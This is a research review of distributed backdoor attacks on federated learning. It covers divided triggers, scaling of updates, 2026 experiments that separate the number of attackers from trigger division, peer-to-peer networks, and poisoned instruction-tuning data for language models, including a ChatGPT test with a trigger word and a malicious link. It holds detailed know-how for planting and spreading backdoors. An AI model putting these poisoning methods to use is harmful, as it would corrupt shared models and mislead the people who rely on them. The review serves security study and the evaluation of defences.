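Spacing the pieces too widely weakened the attack. With one bar in each corner of the image, the success rate was low on all three image datasets, both immediately and later. Xie and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, cannot detect pieces so far apart as one trigger. Lian and colleagues later found that pieces in the corners worked well on CIFAR-10, so this result does not hold in general. On MNIST, even moderate spacing could fail if it moved the lower right bar into the centre of the image. The attack worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with no gaps between the pieces, but the backdoor faded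 sooner.

Longer bars raised the success rate up to a point, then made little difference. On MNIST, single-pixel bars were too small. A single attacker using all four pixels also did badly, with the success rate falling below 10% within four rounds. Gu and colleagues needed only one bright pixel on the same digits, but they poisoned the whole training process. Here, thousands of clean images from other participants continue to shape the model after the attack.

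### Timing, scaling and the share of poisoned data

The attack worked poorly when all four participants sent enlarged updates in the same round. Each update is large enough to replace the shared model alone, so together they change the weights too much. If each attacker wants to raise a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, the four updates raise it by 0.40, to 0.90. The resulting model fails at its normal task. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, cooperating attackers avoid this by dividing a single enlarged update among themselves whenever the server selects several of them.

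Very long intervals can also make the attack fail, because the effect of the first piece may fade before the last one arrives. On MNIST and the loan data, an intermediate interval worked best. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, any interval from 1 to 50 rounds gave about the same result. The effect of a single piece can evidently last a long time in these models, which would help attackers who have to wait for the server to select them.

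A larger scaling factor made the backdoor stronger and more durable. On CIFAR-10, the initial success rate was above 90% for factors over 40 and hardly rose beyond that, but larger factors still helped the backdoor last. They also make the update more conspicuous and, in larger networks, damage the model. With a factor of 110, the accuracy of the Tiny ImageNet model fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack. Normal accuracy usually returned within some rounds, but a server that tests each new model on clean images would detect such a fall immediately.

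Adding more poisoned samples to each batch helped the attack up to a point and then did harm. An attacker who trains only on poisoned samples produces a model that is poor at the normal task, and scaling the attacker's update makes that model override the shared one. The shared model then had to relearn its task, which took up to 90 rounds on CIFAR-10 and up to 40 on Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST it never recovered. It labelled every image a 2, which gave a misleading attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10%.

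### Equal pixels, unequal numbers of attackers

To compare the divided trigger fairly with a single attacker's full trigger, Xie and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels nearly equal. On MNIST, each attacker poisons 20 of the 64 images in a batch. The single attacker adds all 16 trigger pixels to each poisoned image, altering 320 pixels per batch. Each of the four DBA attackers adds 4 pixels per poisoned image, altering 80 per batch, for a combined total of 320. Over the whole training, the divided trigger altered between 96.4% and 99.2% as many pixels as the full one, depending on the dataset.

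But the four attackers also contribute 80 poisoned images to the single attacker's 20, and they send four poisoned updates instead of one. With repeated poisoning and plain averaging, they supply four of the ten updates in every round, which gives them 40% of the average compared with 10% for the single attacker. With enlarged updates, they replace the shared model four times instead of once. Matching the number of trigger pixels does not offset these differences, because each poisoned image also carries a false label and each update has its own weight in the average.

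The number of attackers can make a large difference even when they don't divide a trigger among themselves. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants and added attackers who all relabelled every 1 as a 7, without using a trigger. The model classified 35.9% of the 1s as 7s with one attacker and 96.2% with two.

An appendix by Xie and colleagues comes closer to separating the two influences. They let the single attacker send as many enlarged updates as the DBA attackers, and reduced the poisoned data in each update accordingly. They did this in two ways:

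| How each update of the single attacker changed | Divided trigger did better on | Single attacker did better on |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller share of poisoned samples in each batch | loans, MNIST | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
| Smaller part of the local data, same share of poisoned samples | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | none |

The advantage of the divided trigger disappeared on two of four datasets in the first version and remained on all three tested in the second. Xie and colleagues consider the first version not entirely fair to DBA, because the single attacker attacks several times and each DBA attacker only once. They suggest that repeated scaling affects complex networks more strongly, which would favour the single attacker on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. If so, the number of scaled updates itself has a strong effect. The main experiments gave the divided trigger four such updates (three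 on the loan data) and the single attacker one.

Xie and colleagues mention in a footnote that several participants can also share the same full trigger, as in earlier work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but they did not include such a group in their comparison. That group would have matched DBA in the number of attackers, updates and poisoned images, so the main difference would have been whether the trigger was divided. Lian and colleagues tested such a group in 2026.

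## Whether dividing the trigger helps: experiments of 2026

DBA's advantage over a single attacker could come from dividing the trigger or from using more attackers. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues separated the two by adding the missing comparison with four attackers who all use the full trigger. Most of the advantage came from the number of attackers. Dividing the trigger had a smaller effect, and it helped or harmed the attack depending on where the pieces were in the image and how long the attackers trained.

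### Comparisons missing from earlier studies

Lian and colleagues first looked for an earlier study that had made this comparison. None of the nineteen papers they read on backdoors that several participants plant together held the attackers fixed while dividing the trigger. Some kept the number of trigger pixels equal, as Xie and colleagues had done, but the number of attackers differed. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), for example, gives each attacker a different combination of the trigger's pieces. Four pieces allow 14 combinations that are neither empty nor complete, so this attack needs 14 attackers, compared with four for DBA.

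Twelve of the nineteen papers also report no results after the attackers stopped poisoning. Their success rates measure how well a backdoor works during the poisoning, but not how long it lasts afterward.

DBA has become a standard test for new defences. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers from major conferences that use it this way, eleven on defences and four on attacks. None tested whether a single piece of the trigger works alone. Eight do not say whether the attackers took part in every round or only when the server happened to select them, and four do not give the number of attackers. Four of the fifteen ran a full-trigger attack with as many attackers as DBA, but none presents it as a comparison with DBA.

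The fifteen papers are a hand-picked sample, and Lian and colleagues could not get the full text of eight other reports on attacks, so the papers they did not read may include an exception.

An earlier study by Dao and colleagues came close to an equal comparison. It gave the full-trigger and divided-trigger attacks the same share of participants (10%), let the server select participants at random, and used triggers with the same total number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the full trigger succeeded 58.2% of the time near the end of the attack and the divided one 37.8%. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, the rates were 65.2% and 0.2%. Dao and colleagues think the divided trigger did worse because attackers selected at random rarely take part in the same round, so the effects of their pieces do not build up together.

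Lian and colleagues do not consider this a clean test, because the poisoned images in the two attacks carried different amounts of the trigger. But this difference results from dividing a trigger, and their own main comparison has it too. A better reason for caution is that Dao and colleagues report matching the number of pixels but not their arrangement.

### Four groups of attackers

The new experiments compare four groups:

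| Group | Attackers | What each attacker adds to the poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | the full trigger |
| B | 4 | the full trigger |
| C | 4 | one piece, a different one for each attacker |
| D | 4 | two pieces, so that each piece belongs to two attackers |

Group C is DBA, and group A is the attacker Xie and colleagues compared it with. B's success rate minus A's is the effect of adding attackers. C's minus B's is the effect of dividing the trigger among the same attackers, and D's minus C's is the effect of letting the pieces overlap. All differences are in percentage points.

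Within each repetition, the groups have the same participants, data and sequence of server selections. If the server happens to select the attackers unusually often, all the groups with four attackers benefit equally.

B and C can be matched in two ways, but not in both at once. Under "same updates", the attackers in B and C send the same number of malicious updates, train on the same number of poisoned images and have the same weight in the average. Under "same pixels", they send the same number of updates and add the same total number of trigger pixels.

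On MNIST, for example, the full trigger has 16 pixels and each attacker poisons 20 images per batch of 64. In group B, one batch from each of the four attackers gives a total of 4 × 20 × 16 = 1,280 trigger pixels. In group C, each poisoned image carries only 4 trigger pixels, for a total of 320. To bring B down to 320, its attackers have to poison 5 images per batch instead of 20, but then they train on a quarter as many false labels. Lian and colleagues used the same updates for the main comparison and ran extra versions of B with fewer poisoned images to match C's total number of trigger pixels.

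The experiments covered six combinations of dataset and network. For both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), they used a small convolutional network and a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutional layers. For CIFAR-10, they used two larger networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. The trigger was DBA's, with the four bars close together.

In each round the server selected ten of 100 participants at random. Over the 200 rounds of the attack, it would select each attacker about 20 times, so B, C and D sent about 80 malicious updates each and A about 20. The attackers did not enlarge their updates. After the 200 rounds, they left, and the honest participants trained for another 100 rounds.

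Random selection matters because an attacker would have to control most of the participants to reliably get four into the same round. For a server that picks ten of 100 participants, as here, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that the attacker would need 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. Lian and colleagues also ran a version with all four attackers in every round, as in DBA's repeated attack, for 20 rounds, again giving 80 malicious updates.

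The experiments comprised 875 runs, but most comparisons rest on just five repetitions with different random seeds. Chance alone would make all five favour the same side one time in 16. Lian and colleagues therefore report how many seeds agree and do not claim statistical significance. They fixed the settings of the first 510 runs in advance and added the other 365, which they call exploratory, after seeing the main results.

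### More attackers or more pieces

The table shows the attack success rate of the full trigger in each group, first at the end of the attack and then after the 100 honest rounds. The server selected participants at random and used no defence.

| Data and network | A: one, full trigger | B: four, full trigger | C: four, one piece each | D: four, two pieces each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7% → 81.6% | 99.3% → 97.5% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
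| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% → 18.4% | 92.0% → 67.3% | 36.0% → 29.0% | 78.8% → 64.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9% → 62.3% | 97.8% → 96.1% | 99.4% → 98.2% | 99.9% → 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9% → 19.0% | 94.4% → 79.3% | 40.6% → 25.3% | 94.3% → 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% → 17.2% | 87.0% → 53.2% | 86.4% → 43.6% | 88.4% → 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% → 23.7% | 81.1% → 60.8% | 75.4% → 44.3% | 82.4% → 58.8% |

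On ResNet-18, four attackers with the full trigger reached 87.0% success, about the same as the 86.4% with the divided trigger (C). The original comparison of A with C could therefore mislead readers into crediting the division of the trigger with the whole 35-point rise from A's 51.5%. After the attack, the divided trigger also faded faster than the full trigger used by the same number of attackers, although DBA is known partly for its persistence.

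Adding attackers raised the success rate in every seed of all 30 comparisons, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The gain was smallest where a single attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time. The largest gain came from a later Fashion-MNIST experiment in which 14 attackers all used the full trigger. With four attackers, the largest was 64.6 points. More poisoned updates predictably make an attack stronger, but in earlier comparisons this gain had been credited to dividing the trigger.

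The effect of dividing the trigger was less uniform. It added 0.2 to 12.5 points on the MLPs, where the full trigger left little room for improvement in most tests. On the small convolutional networks it subtracted up to 56.1 points, and on MNIST the four attackers with pieces did worse at first than a single attacker with the full trigger. The averages there combine seeds in which the divided trigger worked about as well as the full one with seeds in which the model hardly learned it.

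Lian and colleagues traced these failures to the amount of training the attackers do. They tried two, four and six passes through the attackers' local data and chose the smallest number at which group B reached a 90% success rate. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST this was two, which is enough to learn a 16-pixel trigger but often too few for a four-pixel piece. With six passes, the divided trigger caught up. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.8 points ahead at the end of the attack and 4.9 points ahead after the honest rounds, and on MNIST it was 1.7 and 8.7 points ahead. The 8.7-point lead is an average over seeds that range from 21.9 points behind to 21.3 ahead, so it is weak evidence that dividing the trigger helps.

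Dividing the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, excluding the small convolutional networks with only two passes. Lian and colleagues describe this as the range under equal tuning, but they looked for the best number of passes for each group only on the two small convolutional networks. Everywhere else, both groups used the number chosen for the full trigger, so the divided trigger might do somewhat better with its own settings.

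The range also assumes the same updates. With the same pixels on ResNet-18, the divided trigger was 5.8 points ahead of the undivided one at the end of the attack and 1.5 points behind after the honest rounds. On the small Fashion-MNIST network with two passes, matching the pixels reduced the divided trigger's deficit at the end of the attack from 53.8 to 30.2 points. Some of the apparent disadvantage of dividing a trigger therefore comes from showing the model less of it.

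The runs in which all four attackers took part in every round partly test Dao and colleagues' explanation. If the pieces need to arrive together, the divided trigger should do better in these runs, and it did somewhat. After the honest rounds, it trailed the full trigger by 6.0 points instead of 9.6 on ResNet-18, 7.7 instead of 16.5 on VGG-11, and 21.2 instead of 54.0 on the small Fashion-MNIST network. But it never beat the full trigger by more than half a point on any convolutional network. The attack in these runs also lasted 20 rounds instead of 200, which may explain some of the improvement.

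Insufficient training could also explain the 0.2% that Dao and colleagues measured on FEMNIST. They used a small convolutional network there, the kind on which pieces most often failed in the later experiments. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Overlapping pieces

Giving each attacker two pieces of the trigger instead of one raised the success rate in 19 of 24 comparisons. After the honest rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor with overlapping pieces had a success rate 10 to 14 points higher than the one with separate pieces. It then worked about as well as the full trigger, though its attackers had used half as many trigger pixels.

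But D minus C does not isolate the effect of the overlap, because each poisoned image in group D also carries twice as much of the trigger. Lian and colleagues therefore compared D with four full-trigger attackers who poisoned half as many images, which makes the total number of trigger pixels about equal. Group D was ahead in every seed, by an average of 3.4 to 12.8 points on the two networks. This comparison does not show whether D's advantage came from the overlap or just from the larger number of poisoned images.

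The more elaborate scheme in *Beyond Traditional Threats* brought little more. Attack success was 0.2 to 9.1 points higher when 14 attackers each used a different combination of trigger pieces than when all 14 used the full trigger. In the same tests, going from one attacker to 14 added 48.7 to 83.4 points.

### DBA's one-off attack repeated

Xie and colleagues had reported that divided triggers last longer, based on attacks in which each attacker sends a single enlarged update. Lian and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Four attackers took turns in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the lone attacker sent one enlarged update in round 7. They also tested a lone attacker who sent an enlarged update in all four rounds.

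Right after the last malicious update, every version of the attack succeeded 90% to 98% of the time. Differences appeared over the next 100 rounds, when the divided trigger kept a success rate 8.5 points higher than that of a lone attacker who attacked once, which reproduces DBA's advantage. But four attackers who each used the full trigger kept a rate 22.8 points higher than that lone attacker's, and they beat the divided trigger in every seed, by 12.8 points on average.

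The single attacker who made four injections was 6.1 points behind the four attackers with the full trigger. The four attackers with pieces of the trigger were 12.8 points behind, so the single attacker outlasted them by about 6.7 points on average. Lian and colleagues conclude that DBA's advantage comes from making four injections, not from dividing the trigger into four pieces.

That conclusion is well supported for CIFAR-10, the only dataset tested. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues' divided trigger still did better than a single attacker who struck equally often, and it is still unknown whether four attackers using the full trigger would close that gap. The repeated test also used different learning rates from DBA's, and in one of the five seeds, the run with a single attacker striking once broke down.

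A more skilful single attacker might need fewer updates. Lian and colleagues tried Neurotoxin, a method that avoids the weights that honest training changes most, so that honest updates overwrite less of the backdoor. On average it did no better than the ordinary single attacker, and it did up to 9.4 points worse. They suspect their adaptation falls short of the original, so the result is only weak evidence of how strong a single attacker can be.

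### Pieces that work alone

In Xie and colleagues' example digits, a single bar had no effect, which suggests that the trigger works only when complete. Lian and colleagues tested this by measuring the success rate of all 15 combinations of the four pieces, from single pieces to the full trigger.

The best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate in models trained on pieces, and 19% in models trained on the full trigger. If the full trigger succeeds on 90% of images, that piece alone would succeed on about 77% and 17%, respectively.

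| Data and network | Best piece relative to full trigger, trained on pieces (C) | Same, trained on full trigger (B) | Models in group C with a piece that succeeds at least 80% of the time | Models in group C whose full trigger succeeds less than 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86% | 4% | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 94% | 25% | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 69% | 11% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
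| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 73% | 16% | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88% | 30% | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 89% | 30% | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The result is clearest for the small convolutional network on MNIST. The full trigger reached 80% success in only three of the ten models, and in all three a single piece also reached 80%. The percentages in the table are for the best of the four pieces, and the others may be much weaker. The table's percentages also exclude models in which the full trigger succeeded less than half the time.

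This happens because each attacker trains the model to assign an image with one bar to the target class, without any training images that would make the other three bars necessary. An attacker who wanted a trigger that works only when complete would have to include correctly labelled images with incomplete triggers.

Lian and colleagues also applied a strict test of whether a backdoor needs all its pieces. To pass, the full trigger had to succeed at least 80% of the time, and every incomplete combination at most 20%. No model in any group passed. Even in models trained on the full trigger, some incomplete set of bars worked more than 20% of the time whenever the full trigger was effective.

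These results are hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' curves for MNIST, where the full trigger's success rose under repeated poisoning without a matching rise for the pieces. The two studies trained their attackers differently, and the example digits came from a model only six rounds into the attack, but neither study explains the conflicting results.

The 19% figure may not hold for other kinds of data. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested backdoors in networks that classify graphs and found that single pieces of a trigger could succeed as often as the full trigger, even when the attackers had trained only on the full trigger. Lian and colleagues tested only patches on images, each made of four pieces.

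If one piece of the trigger works alone, an attacker can use a smaller mark or rely on the trigger still working when part of it is covered. Blocking the full trigger is therefore not enough for a defender, because a filter that recognises the four bars together could let through an image with only one of them. The experiments in the fifteen papers that tested against DBA would not have detected this.

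### Pieces in the corners of the image

All the comparisons so far used DBA's compact layout. In later runs, Lian and colleagues moved the four bars to the four corners of the image, for both the divided and the full trigger. The table shows how many points the divided trigger was ahead of (+) or behind (−) the full trigger, with the same four attackers and updates. In each cell, the first number is from the end of the attack and the second is from 100 honest rounds later.

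| Data and network | Compact layout | Pieces in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6, −9.6 | +7.1, +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7, −16.5 | +5.8, +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | −1.2, −7.0 | +6.8, +18.5 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.2, −1.3 | +1.5, +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1, +0.1 | +0.2, +0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | −53.8, −54.0 | −62.9, −48.4 |
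| MNIST, small convolutional network | −56.1, −38.3 | −63.0, −35.1 |

In the first four rows, the divided trigger succeeded more often in every seed once its pieces were in the corners. The gain on traffic signs is small, but on CIFAR-10 it is as large as some of the gains from adding attackers. On Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18, both triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time, so that row cannot show whether the layout matters.

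The improvement on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the divided trigger. With ResNet-18, moving the bars to the corners raised the divided trigger's success rate after the honest rounds by 28.5 points, from about 44% to 72%, but raised the full trigger's by only 2.3 points. Moving the bars just 8 pixels apart had an intermediate effect and put the divided trigger 3.8 points ahead. When the two triggers were matched on pixels instead of updates, the divided trigger led by 29.0 points with the bars in the corners.

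Lian and colleagues do not know why this happens. The corner layout changes both the distance between the pieces and their position in the image, and the experiments do not separate the effects of the two.

The small convolutional networks are the exception: on them, the divided trigger did far worse than the full trigger in both layouts. In these runs the attackers again trained for only two passes, the number chosen for the full trigger. Training for six passes had closed the gap in the compact layout, but Lian and colleagues did not try six passes with the pieces in the corners.

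### An opposite result from 2020

When Xie and colleagues placed one bar in each corner, the attack did badly on all three of their image datasets. The two studies agree on MNIST but contradict each other on CIFAR-10. Different baselines cannot explain the contradiction, because in the newer study corner placement improved the divided trigger's own success rate as well as its lead over the full trigger.

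The experiments differ in many respects:

| | Xie and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared in the corners | divided trigger with wide and narrow gaps | divided trigger and full trigger |
| Malicious updates | 4, one from each attacker | about 80 |
| Size of these updates | enlarged 100 times | normal |
| When attackers took part | in planned rounds | whenever the server selected them |
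| Server's learning rate | 0.1 | 1 |
| Attackers' training on CIFAR-10 | 6 passes, learning rate 0.05 | 6 passes, learning rate 0.01 |
| Attackers' training on MNIST | 10 passes, learning rate 0.05 | 2 passes, learning rate 0.01 |
| Honest participants' learning rate on CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Networks on CIFAR-10 | a lightweight ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 and VGG-11 |
| Last measurement on CIFAR-10 | 90 rounds after the attack | 100 rounds after the attack |

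Xie and colleagues blamed the convolutional layers for the failure, but ResNet-18 and VGG-11 also have convolutional layers, so such layers cannot be a general obstacle. A model that has learned each piece as a separate trigger would not need to recognise the pieces as one pattern. It may, however, need repeated exposure to each piece, and in the older experiment every piece reached the shared model in a single update. This explanation would fit both results, but so might differences in learning rates or update size.

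An experiment with enlarged one-off updates and trigger pieces in the corners would narrow this down, but Lian and colleagues ran their version of the one-off attack only with the compact layout.

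## Distributed backdoors beyond image patches and a central server

Attackers can divide a trigger even when the inputs are not images and no server combines the updates. Researchers have tried this in graphs, in recordings of events over time, and in networks whose participants exchange models directly. In federated tuning of language models, an attacker can also spread a backdoor through the data of honest participants without controlling any of them.

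Researchers use the term "distributed backdoor" both for attacks that divide a trigger and for attacks that only coordinate several participants. Of the 19 studies Lian and colleagues reviewed, 14 tested a divided trigger and 5 tested only coordination. For example, Lyu, Han and Wang (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, call their method a distributed backdoor attack, but their attackers jointly tune one trigger and limit how much each poisoned model changes. In *Act in Collusion* (2024), each malicious participant plants a separate backdoor with its own trigger and target class. Thirty rounds after the attack, three such backdoors each still succeeded more than 93% of the time.

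### Passing models between neighbours

In decentralised federated learning, each participant exchanges models with a few others, its neighbours. It averages their models with its own, trains on its local data and sends them the result. Participants therefore end up with somewhat different models, and a backdoor can work well in one and badly in another.

A backdoor spreads one connection at a time and weakens as it spreads. Suppose the participants form a ring and each averages its model equally with its two neighbours' models. An attacker raises one weight by 0.9. After one exchange, the attacker and both neighbours have an increase of 0.3. After two exchanges, the increase is still 0.3 at the attacker, but 0.2 at the neighbours and 0.1 at the participants two steps away. Honest training between exchanges can shrink the increase further.

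Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) observed this weakening on CIFAR-10 in *DBA-DFL*. One participant, the attacker, trained its model to label a picture of a shark as a ship, and the researchers tracked how readily other participants' models did the same. The farther a participant was from the attacker, the more its model's response differed from the attacker's.

They then divided a trigger among the attackers, as Xie and colleagues had done in a system with a central server. The attack succeeded much less often when the attackers were spread unevenly across the network than when they were spread evenly. A divided trigger may be especially sensitive to the attackers' positions, because a participant can be close to the attacker with one piece and far from those with the others.

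In the main tests, 10 randomly chosen participants out of 40 were attackers. They could communicate with each other but could not choose their positions, and each knew only its own neighbours. The method therefore estimates the distances between them first:

1. Each attacker chooses an image as its signature and trains its model to give that image an arbitrary label.
2. Early in training, the other attackers record how strongly their own models adopt this label.
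3. A network trained beforehand on other federations estimates the distance between two attackers from the difference between their records.
4. The attackers form clusters with others nearby.
5. Each cluster divides the whole trigger among its members and reassigns the pieces at random in every round.

Every part of the network near a cluster then receives all the pieces. The pieces are also larger. With ten attackers in three clusters, the average piece is about three times as large as if all ten divided one trigger.

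The table shows attack success rates on a ring with two learning methods, DSGD and Swift. Swift lets participants continue without waiting for their neighbours.

| How the attackers use the trigger | DSGD | Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Divided among all attackers (DBA) | 71.2% | 65.6% |
| Not divided | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Divided within each of 2 clusters | 81.2% | 78.9% |
| Divided within each of 3 clusters | 83.1% | 80.1% |
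| Divided within each of 4 clusters | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| Divided within each of 5 clusters | 78.8% | 75.2% |

Dividing the trigger among all attackers was less effective than leaving it whole. Using clusters usually worked better than the whole trigger, but by at most 6.7 percentage points, and five clusters with Swift did worse. On a ring of tightly connected groups, three clusters with Swift reached a success rate of 89.3%, probably because the backdoor had fewer steps to travel. When every participant ran one of two existing defences, the success rate with three clusters on the simple ring fell by at most 4.4 percentage points.

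The comparison with the undivided trigger is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not state how many attackers used it. They write that an attack with very many clusters resembles the undivided-trigger attack, which suggests that all ten attackers had the full trigger. But they also write that they had to poison more images in the undivided-trigger attack to match the number of trigger pixels, which would be necessary only if fewer attackers took part. Since the number of attackers can matter more than whether the trigger is divided, the small lead is weak evidence that dividing the trigger within clusters helps.

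### Attackers who choose their positions

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who can choose which participants to compromise. Each attacker poisons its data with the same complete pattern, as in BadNets, rather than a piece of it, and enlarges its updates. In several kinds of network, controlling 5% of the participants, or three in a network of 60, was enough for a high success rate without a loss of clean accuracy, provided that the attackers held well-chosen positions.

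They ranked positions in four ways, including the number of connections and PageRank, a measure of importance originally developed for web pages. Another ranking, effective network size, favours participants who link groups that otherwise have little contact. For a participant with $n$ neighbours and $t$ connections among those neighbours, it is

$$e = n - \frac{2t}{n}$$

A participant with six neighbours scores 6 if none of them are connected to each other, but only 1 if all of them are, with 15 connections between them. In the second case, a backdoor can easily spread among the neighbours without this participant, so the attacker gains less by compromising it.

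The attack also worked when the attackers could see only 20% of the network, and it became stronger when they caused connection failures that kept updates from arriving. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable. Syros and colleagues attribute this to the hubs, but some of the vulnerability may come from the density of the network. In the 60-participant networks they describe, participants in the one with hubs had 19.2 neighbours on average, compared with 12 and 5.5 in two networks without pronounced hubs.

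### Overlapping pieces and absent attackers

With a central server, an attacker's position in the network doesn't matter, but whether the server selects that attacker does. If each attacker holds a different piece of the trigger and the server never selects one of the attackers, the model never learns that attacker's piece. Attackers can reduce this risk by sharing pieces. For example, attacker 1 could hold pieces 1 and 2, attacker 2 pieces 2 and 3, attacker 3 pieces 3 and 4, and attacker 4 pieces 4 and 1. Each piece then has two holders, so any three attackers cover the full trigger. Two attackers cover it only if they have no piece in common, as with attackers 1 and 3.

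More generally, if $n$ attackers each hold $m$ consecutive pieces of a trigger with $n$ pieces, every piece has $m$ holders. A piece can be missing only if all $m$ are absent, so any

$$n-m+1$$

attackers are enough. The benefit is largest in short attacks. If a server selects ten of 100 participants at random in each of ten rounds, the chance that all four separate pieces reach the model is about 18%. With the overlapping pairs, it is about 67%. Over 200 rounds, the server would almost certainly select every attacker, so overlap would add almost nothing to coverage.

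Lian and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, SSRDBA, which borrows from secret sharing, a cryptographic method in which any large enough group can reconstruct a secret. They tested it with attackers who refused to cooperate. But in two of their three settings, the server selected every participant in every round, so those tests did not include attackers who were absent by chance.

The attack in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, called FCBA, also divides the trigger into overlapping shares. Each piece appears in seven of its 14 attackers' combinations, so any eight attackers cover the full trigger. Each attacker sends a single enlarged update, and only honest participants train the model afterwards. These are the success rates after 120 honest rounds:

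| Dataset | FCBA, 14 attackers | DBA, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| German traffic signs, 16 classes | 57.8% | 1.0% |

All 14 attackers took part, so the experiments measured how long the backdoor lasts but did not test whether it survives missing attackers. They also did not isolate the effect of the overlap. On MNIST, both attacks used 84 pieces per batch in total, but FCBA sent 14 enlarged updates and DBA only four. Each FCBA attacker poisoned 3 images per batch with two pieces on average (14 × 3 × 2), and each DBA attacker poisoned 21 images with one piece (4 × 21 × 1).

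An appendix to the paper partly separates these influences. When four DBA attackers spread the same number of trigger pixels over 14 rounds of poisoning, their backdoor lasted longer than with four rounds. Using 14 attackers with one piece of the trigger each had no consistent effect across the datasets. The paper concludes that both the combinations and the extra rounds help. The combinations probably contribute less, since Lian and colleagues found that they gave only a small gain over 14 attackers who all used the full trigger.

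SATA, another attack in their review, divides the trigger among the attackers, but each attacker learns to associate its own piece with the others during local training. Five of 50 participants were attackers, and the server selected ten participants at random in each of 200 rounds. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the backdoor succeeded on 86.7% of triggered images in the best of three runs. The server would have selected each attacker about 40 times, so this is again evidence that the backdoor persists, not that the attack works when some attackers never take part.

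A missing piece may also do less damage than these designs assume, since models trained on separate pieces often respond to a single one.

### Pieces of graphs and slices of time

A model can treat a molecule as a graph of connected atoms, and attackers can split a trigger for such data into several small subgraphs, each inserting a different one into its own training data. Opt-GDBA, by Lian and colleagues, splits the trigger this way and also optimises the shape and location of each piece. In its experiments, 20% of the participants were attackers, half of all participants took part in each round, and the attackers poisoned half of their training graphs. Time Bandits splits the trigger along the time axis of recordings such as hand gestures, so that each attacker poisons a different time slice. In experiments with 10 to 50 devices, the backdoor could disappear if the server selected attackers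 only early in training. NI-GDBA is also presented as a distributed backdoor attack on graphs, but its attackers do not tamper with training and alter only the graphs given to the finished model, so it plants no backdoor in the sense used for the other attacks.

### Poisoned text in honest participants' data

Organisations can also fine-tune a language model together without sharing their data. Each participant typically trains a LoRA adapter, and the server averages the adapters. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) examines the case where all the participants are honest but some of their training data is poisoned. The poisoned samples are spread among the participants, and each sample contains the complete trigger rather than a piece of it. The attacker does not control any participant.

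Such samples could reach participants through public datasets or collected chatbot conversations. For example, Zhao and colleagues told ChatGPT to add a link to a malicious website whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly", and it did so in its next answer. A model later trained on many such conversations might learn the same association, although the instruction did not plant a backdoor in ChatGPT itself.

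They tested the attack with ten participants, two 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of factual questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or rare strings such as "cf" and "tq". The table shows the success rate with 10% of the training data poisoned, followed by clean accuracy in brackets.

| Questions and trigger | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, "Firstly" | 94.5% (47.4%) | 99.5% (45.7%) |
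| TriviaQA, rare strings | 95.1% (46.8%) | 98.2% (44.4%) |
| SimpleQuestions, "Firstly" | 98.5% (30.5%) | 95.2% (30.2%) |
| SimpleQuestions, rare strings | 98.1% (30.9%) | 92.8% (30.0%) |

An ordinary word triggered the backdoor about as well as a rare string, and a search for strange text in the training data would miss the ordinary word. Clean accuracy fell only slightly as Zhao and colleagues increased the share of poisoned data.

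Spreading the poisoned samples across more participants seems to make them more effective. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when 2% of every participant's data was poisoned, but only a little over 60% of the time when four of the ten participants each had 10% of their data poisoned. If all participants hold equal amounts of data, the second case involves twice as many poisoned samples, or 4% of the total. With only one affected participant, the success rate was below 1%.

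### How the backdoor accumulates in the average

Zhao and colleagues explain the attack by the direction of the updates. All affected participants learn the same association, so their updates share a component that averaging preserves. To measure it, they take the average update of the affected participants, subtract that of the unaffected ones and scale the difference to length 1. With $v$ for this direction and $\Delta$ for the combined update, the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

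$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{(\Delta\cdot v)^2}{\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot v)\,v\|^2}$$

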